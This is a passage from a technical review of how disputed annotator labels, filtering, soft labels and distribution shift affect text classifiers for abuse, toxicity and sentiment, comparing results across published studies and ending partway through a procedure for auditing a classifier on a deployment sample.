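Disputed tweets did less damage when they made up less of the training set. Adding them to both the unanimous and the four-to-one tweets, so that they were a third of the total, lowered performance by only 1 point. The team projects that three-to-two tweets make up 12% of ordinary tweets about these topics. The loss might be smaller still at that share, though the team didn't test this.

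Training on unanimous tweets also worked better than training on three-to-two tweets when the classifier was tested on a new topic, and the gap grew from 11 points to 15. Still, training on all the tweets did about as well as training on the unanimous ones alone, .722 against .719, though it required three times as many labels.

Leonardelli and colleagues also tried training BERT on a large general dataset of abusive tweets first, which reduced most of the differences. BERT then scored .757 when trained on the unanimous tweets and .752 when trained on the full set. On a new topic, the scores were .747 and .737. Filtering out disputed items may therefore help less when a classifier has already learned a similar task.

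Training on clear tweets didn't noticeably hurt performance on disputed ones. On test tweets that split annotators three to two, the classifier trained on unanimous tweets had an F1 of .552, while the one trained on three-to-two tweets had .567. On unanimous test tweets, the first scored .847 and the second .662. Adding four-to-one tweets to the unanimous training set raised F1 on the three-to-two test tweets from .552 to .574. This was the best result, but the addition doubled the training data. If the test set had about 300 tweets at each level of agreement, as the proportions suggest, the gain amounts to about seven tweets.

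These results weaken the claim by Kenyon-Dean and colleagues that a system trained on filtered data will inevitably mislabel disputed tweets. Such a system does badly on disputed tweets, but so does one trained only on them.

Hase (2024) found something similar for question answering in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*. Language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters scored almost as well on college-level science questions after training on third-grade questions as after training on college questions. Hase points out that hard questions can cost twice as much to label and have twice as many wrong labels, and that easy training data then gives better results even on hard questions. However, these experiments are only loosely relevant to the case for filtering, because a hard science question has a correct answer that experts can find, while a disputed tweet may not have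 one.

### When the extra data wins

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues got better results on their sentiment data when they kept the disputed tweets in the training set. They tested classifiers on tweets from each agreement level, comparing training on all levels with training on that level alone.

| Test tweets | Macro F1, trained on all levels | Macro F1, trained on the matching level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 agree | .803 | .793 |
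| 4 of 5 agree | .680 | .652 |
| 3 of 5 agree | .533 | .491 |

The full training set had about 5,100 tweets, of which about 1,900 were unanimous. The first row shows that training on only the unanimous tweets made the classifier slightly worse even on unanimous tweets, so any hard case bias was smaller than the benefit of the extra data. The experiment didn't include the milder option of dropping only the three-to-two tweets, which worked best for Leonardelli and colleagues.

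Filtering can also change the mix of classes. Most sentiment tweets with unanimous labels are objective, so a classifier trained only on those has few examples of feeling to learn from. On unanimous test tweets, it had higher precision than a classifier trained on all the tweets, but lower average recall (.761 compared with .821).

Removing disputed items can sharply reduce the share of the class of interest when that class is rare. In Leonardelli and colleagues' projection, 11.4% of tweets are offensive by majority vote. Keeping only tweets with unanimous labels would remove 70% of the offensive tweets but only 26% of the others, and the offensive share would fall to 4.9%. In HateXplain, according to the counts in *More Than a Model*, requiring unanimity removes 68% of the offensive posts, 50% of the hate speech and 34% of the normal posts.

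Leonardelli and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by balancing the classes at every agreement level. Filtering a dataset doesn't produce that balance automatically. Giving the rare class more weight during training can correct the proportions but doesn't replace the lost examples.

### Soft labels

A builder can also keep the disputed texts and train the classifier on how annotators' votes were split on each one. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) supports this, arguing that single labels make a classifier overconfident about texts that people read differently.

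Suppose 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, and the classifier currently gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9. Training moves this probability toward a target, by an amount that depends on the gap between them. A majority label sets the target at 1, so the gap is 0.1 and training raises the probability, while a soft label sets the target at 0.6, so the gap is 0.3 and training lowers it.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares this with drawing one label at random from the votes on each pass through the data. For the comment above, the difference is −0.1 on 60% of passes and +0.9 on the other 40%, which averages to the same +0.3. Training is noisier, especially on the most disputed texts, but the method works with software that accepts only one label per text. Another version cycles through the votes in shuffled order, so the classifier trains on each vote once before any repeats.

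Soft labels did little to improve the accuracy of text classifiers in these experiments. Jamison and Gurevych found no improvement over majority labels in four of their five tasks, and only a tiny one in the fifth. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues got an overall accuracy of 69.1% with either kind of label. On disputed posts, they got 57.7% with soft labels and 57.9% with majority labels. Soft labels did reduce overconfidence. On posts that annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers fell from .710 to .648.

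The results for images are better. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on a dataset with many ambiguous images, compared with majority labels from the same votes. The gain was much smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, which people rarely dispute. The results for HateXplain may be worse partly because it has only three votes per post, which makes its soft labels very rough. An experiment with more votes per text would help settle this.

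### One output per annotator

Majority labels can be inconsistent when different people label different texts. Suppose some annotators find a phrase hateful and others don't. Two posts containing the phrase may get opposite labels just because different people labeled them, even if every annotator was consistent.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) keep disputed items in the training set by predicting each annotator's label separately. BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. During training, each text updates BERT and the output layers of the people who labelled it. For new text, the final label is the majority vote of all the predicted labels.

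The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 annotators. The method's F1 against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. Training took only about 9% longer. Training a separate model for each annotator took almost eight times as long as training on majority labels and lowered F1 to 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

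Sparse labels can also be a problem when the annotators share one model. On a dataset of Reddit posts with 82 annotators, a model with a separate output for each annotator beat one trained on majority labels for only two of six emotions. Without the annotators who had 1,000 or fewer labels, it beat the majority-label model for four of the six, but the differences were mostly within the normal variation between runs.

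Muhumuza and colleagues had worse results on HateXplain with 106 annotators, some of whom had labelled only about 50 training posts. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 82.6% on unanimous posts but fell from 57.9% to 54.5% on disputed posts. On disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", it fell from 45% to 25%. They averaged the outputs into one answer, and they acknowledge that this can erase minority views that individual outputs have learned.

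### Grouping similar annotators

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, deal with sparse labels by grouping annotators who tend to agree:

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate how often they agree on the texts both have labelled, usually with a correction for chance.
2. Sort the annotators into as many groups as the smallest number of labels on any text, usually three.
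3. Take a majority vote within each group, and train a classifier with one output per group.
4. For new text, take a majority vote of the outputs.

The team used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. Grouping applied to the 15 datasets that had more annotators than labels per text. On all 15, the grouped classifiers with separate output layers on a shared model scored higher than classifiers trained on majority labels, by an average of 11.4 points of macro F1. They also scored higher than classifiers with one output per annotator on 11 of the 15.

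The 11.4 points are misleading, because some of the majority-label classifiers seem to have learned nothing. On the Nigerian Pidgin, Mozambican Portuguese and English hate speech datasets, their scores almost exactly match those from always choosing the most common class. For example, 91% of the English posts are not hateful, so always answering "not hate" gives a macro F1 of about 47.5, and the reported score is 47.4. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a working classifier on majority labels for the same English posts, which come from Gab. The paper reports two different majority-label scores, 51.9 and 21.9, for a fourth dataset, in Yorùbá.

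Without these four datasets, the average gain is 4.6 points. That would still be a large improvement, but the scores vary so much between methods that training may have been unstable on other datasets too. On Igbo hate speech, for example, two ways of predicting individual annotators' labels scored 27.0 and 88.2. Grouping looks promising for datasets with many annotators who each labelled few texts, but someone should repeat the comparison with properly trained baselines.

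### Automatic filters

Many datasets have only one label per text, so a builder can't measure agreement. Automatic filters instead flag labels that are hard for a classifier to predict. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared two such filters in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*.

Confident Learning splits the training data into parts, four in this case, and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It flags a text if the model's probability for a class other than the text's label reaches that class's threshold. The threshold is the average probability the model gives the class on texts carrying that label.

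Dataset Cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one model and records the probability it gives to each text's label after every pass through the data. Shevchenko and Bruches removed the texts with the lowest average probability. A text counts as "ambiguous" in this method if the probability varies a lot between passes. The term describes the model's behaviour, so people may not find such a text ambiguous.

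The most useful part of the experiment is a control in which the team removed the same number of texts at random. The datasets are all in Russian and cover emotions in forum posts, whether sentences are acceptable Russian, and textual entailment.

| Dataset (training texts) | Filter | Removed | Macro F1 before | After filter | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (49,123) | Confident Learning | 3.8% | .935 | .932 | .933 |
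| | Dataset Cartography | 9.3% | .935 | .926 | .924 |
| Acceptability (8,524) | Confident Learning | 18.4% | .664 | .626 | .610 |
| | Dataset Cartography | 14.5% | .664 | .644 | .630 |
| Entailment (2,337) | Confident Learning | 35.5% | .644 | .658 | .523 |
| | Dataset Cartography | 11.0% | .644 | .644 | .585 |

Filtering usually lowered scores less than random removal did, so the filters seem to pick out less useful texts. But only one of the six filtered classifiers beat the unfiltered one, and its 1.3-point lead amounts to about four texts in a test set of about 290. Shevchenko and Bruches also ran each experiment only once. Removing a random 11% of the entailment data lowered the score by 6 points, a surprisingly large drop that suggests results vary a lot from run to run.

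A filter based on a classifier's predictions can also mistake good examples of a rare class for errors, because classifiers tend to be bad at recognising rare classes. Of the 1,567 sentences that Confident Learning removed from the acceptability data, 1,289 had the rarer label, "unacceptable". Shevchenko and Bruches didn't have anyone check the removed texts by hand. A builder should read a sample of the flagged texts before deleting any.

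### Whose views filtering removes

Majority voting discards the minority's labels but keeps the text, while filtering removes the whole item. Filtering is sometimes the milder choice because it avoids teaching the classifier that the minority is wrong, but it can also hide the minority's view more thoroughly.

Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a group that finds a certain phrase offensive, and nobody else does. Five random annotators label each text containing the phrase. The group has a majority on about 6% of these texts, which are therefore labelled "offensive". If the builder keeps only texts with unanimous labels, 33% remain, almost all because no member of the group happened to label them. Only about 0.1% of the remaining texts are labelled "offensive", so the phrase appears in the filtered data almost entirely as an example of acceptable language.

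Real groups are rarely this uniform, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech.

Disagreement in HateXplain also seems to reflect different standards more than careless reading. Annotators marked the words that led them to their label, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared these words on posts that some annotators had labeled "hate speech" and others "offensive". In 58% of pairs who chose different labels, both people marked at least half of the words that either one marked. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. Filtering out these posts would remove the examples that show where different people separate hate speech from offensive language.

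Soft labels record what share of annotators disagreed with the majority, but not whether the same people disagreed each time. A model with separate outputs for individual annotators or groups can show this, provided the builder uses those outputs separately. Combining them by majority vote discards the minority view again.

### Choosing what to keep

Filtering is most likely to help when the disputed labels are mostly mistakes, every class has plenty of clear data, and errors on clear text matter most. A moderate filter is the safest to try first. With five annotators and two labels, that means dropping items split three to two and keeping those split four to one. The case for filtering is weaker if the dataset is small, if one class is rare or heavily disputed, or if the dissenting votes come from people the classifier will affect.

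The evidence comes mostly from small classifiers and older language models, and the effects are usually small. A builder using a current model should therefore train on their own data with and without the disputed items, several times each, and compare the results. If the scores are about the same, it is better to keep the disputed items, because removing them discards some people's views for no measurable benefit. Even if filtering improves the scores, the builder should store the removed texts and all their votes, since a later model may learn more from them.

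## How else real text differs from curated text

A classifier can do worse in use than it did in testing, even if its builder kept every disputed item. The test items usually come from the same collection as the training items. For example, both might be tweets found with the same search words in the same month. Text from elsewhere can differ in what people write, how common each class is, and what the label means.

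### Three kinds of distribution shift

The company that looks for complaints in tweets could run into each of these changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the share of each kind of text | The chance that a given text counts as a complaint | The company runs the classifier on emails, which are longer and more polite |
| Class shares: the share of texts that are complaints | The mix of texts among complaints, and the mix among everything else | A delivery strike triples the number of complaints, but people word them as before |
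| Label meaning: the chance that a given text counts as a complaint | The share of each kind of text | A new manager decides that suggestions count as complaints |

Researchers call these covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, and they affect scores in different ways. A change in the inputs matters if the classifier is better at some kinds of text than others:

accuracy = sum over kinds of text of (share of that kind × accuracy on that kind)

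Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of short messages and 75% of long ones. If the share of long messages rises from 10% to 80%, its overall accuracy falls from 93% to 79%, even though its accuracy on each length stays the same.

For a change in class shares, the formula is:

accuracy = share of complaints × recall + share of other texts × (1 − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of texts outside the target class that the classifier wrongly flags. As in the first complaints example, this rate and recall stay the same when only the class shares change, but precision can fall sharply, which lowers F1.

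If only the label's meaning changes, the classifier gives the same answers as before and the builder marks them differently:

largest possible change in accuracy = share of texts whose label changes

If 8% of messages are suggestions, the manager's decision can't move accuracy by more than 8 points.

Moving to a new dataset often changes all three at once, and the label's meaning can change even when the posts don't. For example, *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges sixteen datasets under two labels and counts HateXplain's offensive posts as hate. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) leaves out posts whose majority label is "offensive". A classifier trained on the merged data learns to label offensive posts as hate, while one trained on the other version gets no examples of them.

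### Filtering by agreement is a selection too

Dropping disputed items changes the mix of texts in a predictable way:

share of a kind of text after filtering = share before × chance that annotators agree on that kind ÷ chance that they agree on any text

Suppose 10% of tweets are sarcastic, and annotators are unanimous on 40% of the sarcastic tweets and 80% of the others. In a dataset of only the unanimous tweets, the sarcastic share falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%. Counting each sarcastic tweet twice would roughly restore the share, but the dataset would still contain only obvious sarcasm and lack the kind that people misread.

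Filtering can also change the share of texts in each class. In Leonardelli and colleagues' projection, it more than halved the offensive share. Filtering can even change what the label means. In the earlier example of a phrase that only one group finds offensive, almost every text left after filtering was labeled "acceptable".

Selecting texts by a model's confidence can have similar effects. Shubeli and colleagues warn that keeping texts on which two models agree may favour easier examples. They also used BERT to label posts from a new dataset, then trained it further on those it labelled most confidently. Its average ROC AUC on that dataset fell from .672 to .647.

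### Abuse on other sites and about other topics

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Three came from roughly random samples to which the builders had added abusive examples. For the other three, the builders had chosen topics or search words likely to turn up abuse. The table gives macro F1, with averages calculated from the published results.

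| Training data | Texts | Own data | Average on the other five | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia), near-random | 312,737 | 88.2 | 69.7 | 85.8 (Founta) | 60.3 (Waseem) |
| Founta (Twitter), near-random | 59,357 | 87.3 | 69.4 | 84.7 (Kaggle) | 61.3 (Kumar) |
| Razavi (various), near-random | 1,525 | 83.3 | 65.6 | 73.3 (Founta) | 60.2 (Warner) |
| Warner (various), chosen topics | 3,438 | 71.8 | 54.9 | 61.8 (Waseem) | 49.3 (Razavi) |
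| Waseem (Twitter), chosen topics | 16,165 | 80.5 | 58.4 | 61.7 (Warner) | 53.0 (Razavi) |
| Kumar (Facebook), chosen topics | 15,000 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 69.3 (Kaggle) | 55.7 (Warner) |

How much a classifier's score falls on new text depends on which scores are compared. The classifier trained on Facebook posts scored 70.4 on its own data and 69.3 on Wikipedia comments, a drop of only 1.1 points. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 88.2 on them, about 19 points higher than the Facebook classifier. Comparing a classifier's new score with its old one shows how misleading the old score was. To see how much training data from the new source would add, we need to compare the two classifiers on the same test set.

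A change of platform doesn't have to lower a classifier's score much. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on Founta's tweets, 1.5 points below one trained on those tweets. In both datasets, about three-quarters of the abusive texts contain an explicitly abusive word, and those words are much the same on both sites.

The Waseem dataset had the biggest average fall. Its makers had searched Twitter for words likely to appear near abuse, and many of its tweets are about women as football commentators. Its words most strongly associated with abuse include "commentator", "football" and "announcer", while in Founta's tweets they are mostly swear words and slurs. Wiegand and colleagues ran the Waseem classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most about 5% were, so at least nine in ten flags were wrong.

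Removing 25 topic words with no real connection to abuse from the dataset and retraining the classifier lowered its F1 on Waseem data from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search words instead lowered it to 76.3. Some of the original score therefore depended on how the dataset's builders had found the tweets.

Some of the score may also have come from recognising who wrote the tweets. Two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one person wrote 99% of the racist ones. Splitting such a dataset at random puts tweets by the same author in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by learning that author's favourite topics and phrases. Wiegand and colleagues don't measure how much this raises the score, but a builder can find out by splitting the data so that no author appears in both sets. Shubeli and colleagues cite similar work by Arango, Pérez and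 Poblete among studies in which high scores depended on a dataset's particular vocabulary or demographics.

The six datasets differ in size as well as topic, and the largest has 200 times as many texts as the smallest. Their share of abuse ranges from 9.6% to 58.1%, which by itself affects macro F1. Annotators may also have had different ideas of what counts as abuse, which could explain part of each fall in performance. Wiegand and colleagues merged all the subtypes of abuse into one label and argue that this removes the differences between annotation schemes, but merging labels doesn't change which texts the annotators judged abusive.

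A change of topic seems to reduce performance less when everything else stays the same. Leonardelli and colleagues used one set of instructions throughout their experiment, and a classifier trained on unanimous tweets lost only about 3 points of F1 when tested on a new topic, partly because it had less training data.

### From social media to chatbots

People also ask more questions and give more instructions when writing to a chatbot than when writing to each other. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of users' opening messages to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and labelled about 7% of them toxic. They then trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on several existing toxicity datasets and tested it on the chatbot messages.

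| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 on chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat's own training messages | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

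Among the six older datasets, training on abuse aimed at chatbots worked best, and it also worked better than training on all six combined. This suggests that the training data's similarity to the new text matters more than the number of sources. All the classifiers were tested on the same data, so a harder test set can't explain the gap of 20 points or more between those trained on the older datasets and the one trained on ToxicChat.

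Ready-made moderation tools also did badly. Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7, although 91% of the messages it flagged were toxic. But its scores still ranked messages usefully. In a trial, a threshold of about 0.04 missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages and let the team skip roughly 60% of the labelling. So much of Perspective's failure was due to the threshold, which a builder can reset with a few hundred labelled messages, though this produces far more false alarms.

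Disagreement between annotators may explain why even the best classifier stopped at 72.1. In the trial, about 7.2% of messages were toxic and the annotators agreed 96.1% of the time. That sounds very high, but if it is an average over pairs of annotators, two people disagreed on 3.9% of messages and both said "toxic" on only about 5.3%. One person's labels scored against another's would then have an F1 of:

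2 × 5.3 / (2 × 5.3 + 3.9) ≈ 0.73

Lin and colleagues discussed every conflict until they agreed, so the final labels should be more consistent than this. They kept the messages they had disagreed about, which makes their test more realistic than a filtered one. However, they don't publish separate scores for those messages, so nobody can tell whether classifiers trained on the older datasets did worse only on disputed messages or on all of them.

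### Crawled web pages

In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 224 languages from short sequences of letters. It had a median F1 of 96.8 on held-out test sets. They then ran it on about 100 billion web documents to collect text in less common languages. Speakers of some of those languages, or of closely related ones, checked samples. In the median language, only about 5% of the sentences were in the right language. Label disagreement can explain very little of this result, because people rarely disagree about which language a sentence is in.

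Performance dropped partly because the test sets were balanced between languages, while some languages are rare on the web. When a language is that rare, even a tiny false alarm rate can mean that most of the text labeled as that language is something else. Web pages also contain kinds of text that were missing from the fairly clean training data.

| Language | Right language in the first crawl | After filtering with a newer model | What had got in |
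|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5% | 33% | English with the word "essay" in it several times |
| Cherokee | 16% | 47% | English written in Cherokee letters for decoration |
| Chechen | 24% | 98% | Russian with spaces between the letters |
| Aymara | 2% | 95% | Text garbled by non-standard fonts |
| Divehi | 99% | 99% | Very little, as no other language uses its script |
| Median | 5.5% | 71.2% | |

The "essay" mistake happened because several of the letter sequences in that word are very common in Oromo. A repeated letter or syllable could have the same effect, because each repetition made the classifier more confident of the wrong answer. Related languages and dialects cause a different problem. Nigerian Pidgin shares so many words with English that filtering sentences with a Pidgin dictionary lets most English through. Caswell and colleagues suggest looking instead for words such as "wetin"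 that are common in Pidgin but don't occur in English.

People can also write a language in a script that is missing from its training data. Most of the text labeled "Uyghur" was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic letters, mislabeled because the training data for those two languages used only Cyrillic.

The newer model was a larger neural network that had also been trained on the noisy crawl. Its average F1 on clean test sets was only slightly higher than the older model's, at 97.5 against 96.1, but the median share of correct sentences rose from 5.5% to 71.2%. Two classifiers can therefore score nearly the same on a clean test set when only one of them is usable.

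These results come from one project that used methods from 2020 to look for rare languages, which is close to a worst case. Telling English from Spanish would be much easier.

### How much of a fall is due to class shares

In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reasons why a classifier scores lower on a new dataset. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a dataset of English posts labelled offensive or not, and tested it without further training on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Macro F1 was .795 on OLID, and .431 on the English, .366 on the French and .254 on the Arabic posts in MLMA.

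Ren and colleagues attribute the whole 36-point fall in English to differences between the datasets, mainly in annotation standards. They subtract those 36 points from the falls in the other languages and treat the remainder, 6.5 points for French and 17.7 for Arabic, as the effect of changing language. They conclude that the dataset matters more than the language.

But the share of offensive posts also changed, from about a third in OLID to 88% in the English MLMA posts. We can estimate the effect of this change alone by assuming that the classifier does as well on each class in MLMA as it did in OLID. There it found 67.9% of the offensive posts, and its macro F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At those rates, out of 1,000 English MLMA posts, it would flag about 599 of the 882 offensive ones and 12 of the 118 others. F1 would be .80 for offensive posts and .42 for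 the rest, for a macro F1 of .61.

| MLMA posts | Share not offensive | Macro F1 expected from class shares alone | Actual macro F1 | Remaining fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8% | .61 | .431 | 18 points |
| French | 20.4% | .68 | .366 | 32 points |
| Arabic | 27.3% | .72 | .254 | 47 points |

About half the fall in English could therefore come from class shares, with no change in what people wrote or what annotators thought. The calculation also makes language look more important. It leaves 14 more points to explain in French than in English, and 29 more in Arabic. That is roughly twice what Ren and colleagues attribute to language in French, and well over one and a half times what they attribute to it in Arabic.

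The remaining 18 points in English reflect differences in both the posts and the labels. MLMA's posts come from searches for words about identity, unlike OLID's. Ren and colleagues also count every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label is "normal", so a post labeled only "fearful" counts as offensive. To separate these causes, someone would have to relabel a sample of MLMA posts using OLID's instructions.

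Vocabulary and grammar may not fully explain the extra fall in other languages. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment with English, Italian and Spanish in which classifiers mistook taboo words in a new language for signs of hate. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, points out that what counts as hate speech depends on context and that annotators judge it differently in different settings. A translated post could therefore need a different label from the original.

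Labelled examples from the new source can restore much of the lost performance. After further training on 500 Arabic posts, the classifier's macro F1 on Arabic rose from .254 to .684, but its score on OLID fell from .795 to .655 because it had partly unlearned the old task. Mixing the old and new data during training limited the drop on OLID to about 3 or 4 points.

### When the new text is simply harder

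A score can also fall because the new text is harder for people too. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using SQuAD, a benchmark in which software answers questions by picking out words from a passage. Their experiment controls for labelling better than any of the studies above, although the task is not classification.

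SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues collected new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They hired crowdworkers to write questions and answers, using the same instructions, website and pay rate as SQuAD. They then ran more than 100 existing systems on the new questions, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the crowdworkers' answers.

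| New passages | Average fall for systems | Fall for people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

If people's scores measure how much harder the new questions were, difficulty accounts for about 3 of the 17 points lost on Amazon reviews, and most of the rest comes from the systems' weakness on unfamiliar text. The best systems lost less. A large version of BERT, for example, fell 11.9 points, from 92.7 to 80.8.

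Part of this weakness appeared on questions that people answered differently. At least three crowdworkers answered each question, and Miller and colleagues found that scores fell less on questions where more of them gave the same answer. A builder who drops disputed items would therefore get a higher score on the original text and underestimate how much the score falls on new text.

This is the only experiment described here that compares falls in accuracy at different levels of agreement. Accuracy can fall because more texts are disputed or because the classifier does worse on clear ones. In the earlier example, a classifier was right about 95% of clear texts and 60% of disputed ones, and 10% of texts were disputed, so its overall accuracy was 91.5%. If 30% of the new texts are disputed, overall accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though accuracy on each kind is unchanged. If the disputed share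 stays at 10% but accuracy on clear texts drops to 87%, overall accuracy is almost the same, at 84.3%. More training data from the new source might help in the second case but would probably do little in the first. A builder can tell the two cases apart only by collecting several votes per item on both the old text and the new.

### When scores do carry over

Miller and colleagues' results are also the best evidence that test scores can help a builder choose between systems, even when they don't predict how well those systems will score on other kinds of text. On new Wikipedia passages, systems scored only about 1.5 points lower on average than on SQuAD's original test questions, even though researchers had been competing on the benchmark for years. On passages from other sources, scores fell but the systems' ranking changed little. A linear fit to the original scores explained 97% of the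 variation in scores on the New York Times, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon reviews.

One exception was XLNet, the top system on the original questions, which lost nearly 10 points on New York Times articles, while similar systems lost far less.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found a less regular pattern across five tasks. Models that scored better on the original data usually scored better on other datasets too, but sometimes scores on the other datasets hardly changed until the original score was already high. For natural language inference, scores on the other datasets often fell before they rose as original scores improved. In one toxicity comparison they fell steadily, but that comparison used new comments altered to mislead classifiers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text.

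Yuan and colleagues wanted a demanding benchmark, so they picked test sets on which scores dropped sharply, and the large drops they report shouldn't be taken as typical. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews was 90.9% accurate on Amazon reviews and 49.9% accurate on the tweets they chose, but it did well on reviews from IMDb and Yelp. A builder moving from one review site to another should expect a much smaller drop.

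Ren and colleagues cite a study of four English abusive-language datasets in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points, depending on the pair of datasets.

### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

Developers can now describe the task to a large language model instead of training a classifier on one dataset. Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2023, using T5, a fairly small language model, as the trained classifier.

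| Sentiment test data | T5 trained on Amazon reviews | GPT-3.5 with instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Tweets | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| DynaSent, partly written to fool classifiers | 47.4% | 74.5% |

GPT-3.5 did worse than T5 on the text that T5 had trained on, but its results varied much less across the other datasets. It still did worse on a dataset of indirect hate speech, where it got 52.7% right and a T5 model trained on other comments got 63.8%.

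More recently, Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on each of three English hate speech datasets (Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain) and tested it on the other two. They compared it with LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, which received only instructions and two examples. The table gives the average ROC AUC over the six pairs of training and test datasets.

| Classifier | Human labels from the new dataset | Average ROC AUC |
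|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on another dataset | 0 | .672 |
| LLaMA with instructions | 0 | .874 |
| BERT trained further on LLaMA's most confident labels | 0 | .861 |
| BERT trained further on human labels | 200 | .765 |
| BERT trained further on human labels | 2,000 | .891 |
| BERT trained further on both kinds of labels | 200 | .865 |
| BERT trained further on both kinds of labels | 2,000 | .899 |

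Without any labels, LLaMA did almost as well as BERT with 2,000 labels from the new dataset. So the gap has narrowed a lot for ranking posts from most to least hateful. Language models are slower and cost more per text, but a builder can use one to label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels.

LLaMA may have been trained on the test posts, since the datasets are older than the model. Shubeli and colleagues couldn't check this, but the training data of OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, is public, and it contains between a third and three-fifths of the test texts. They then tested OLMo on another dataset, ToxiGen, after removing every text that matched OLMo's training data. It scored .870, about the same as its .873 on the original three datasets, so memorised text probably isn't the main reason for the good results.

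ROC AUC does not reveal a problem with the threshold, though. Among posts where LLaMA gave one label a probability of at least 85%, that label was wrong for 7% in Davidson, 24% in HatEval and 35% in HateXplain. Almost all the HateXplain errors were posts that LLaMA labelled hateful and the annotators did not. LLaMA seems to apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateXplain's annotators, so the errors may reflect a difference in the label's meaning more than difficulty with unfamiliar text. A system that removed every post LLaMA confidently labelled hateful would remove many that the annotators considered acceptable.

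Curation also partly explains the low error rate on Davidson. Shubeli and colleagues dropped the tweets that most annotators had called offensive and none had called hate speech, which removed much of the middle ground between hateful and harmless tweets.

Testing on a random split can overstate how well a classifier will do on new data. BERT, trained further on LLaMA's labels and 2,000 human labels from the HatEval training data, scored about .87 on other posts from that training data but only .66 to .68 on HatEval's official test set. Tweets containing certain hashtags and terms were labelled as hate at different rates in the two sets, so what BERT had learned about those words no longer held. LLaMA, which hadn't been trained on HatEval's data, fell only from .799 to .763. A builder who tested only on a random split would have chosen BERT, although LLaMA scored higher on the official test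 set.

Other evidence on language models is mixed. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that prompting them has not consistently worked better for hate speech, but the studies it cites are from 2023 and 2024. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which moderation systems based on different language models often made inconsistent decisions about the same kind of content, so a builder can't assume that one model's results will hold for another. But in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, models given the same written instructions as people matched human labels on clear texts nearly as often as people did. Written instructions can give a language model a particular project's definition of a label, which a classifier trained on someone else's dataset doesn't have.

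None of these experiments isolates the effect of time. Slang and topics change, and a language model's training data stop at a certain date. Yuan and colleagues point out that only text published after that date is certain to be new to the model. To learn how a language model handles unfamiliar text, a builder should therefore test it on posts written since then.

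## Estimating performance on a sample of real text

The surest way to learn how a classifier will perform in use is to have people label a deployment sample, meaning texts drawn at random from the stream it will work on, with none discarded. The full audit goes like this:

1. Define the stream. Write down which texts will reach the classifier, over what period, and after which other filters. Decide whether a post with a million views counts once or a million times.
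2. Draw texts at random from the whole period.
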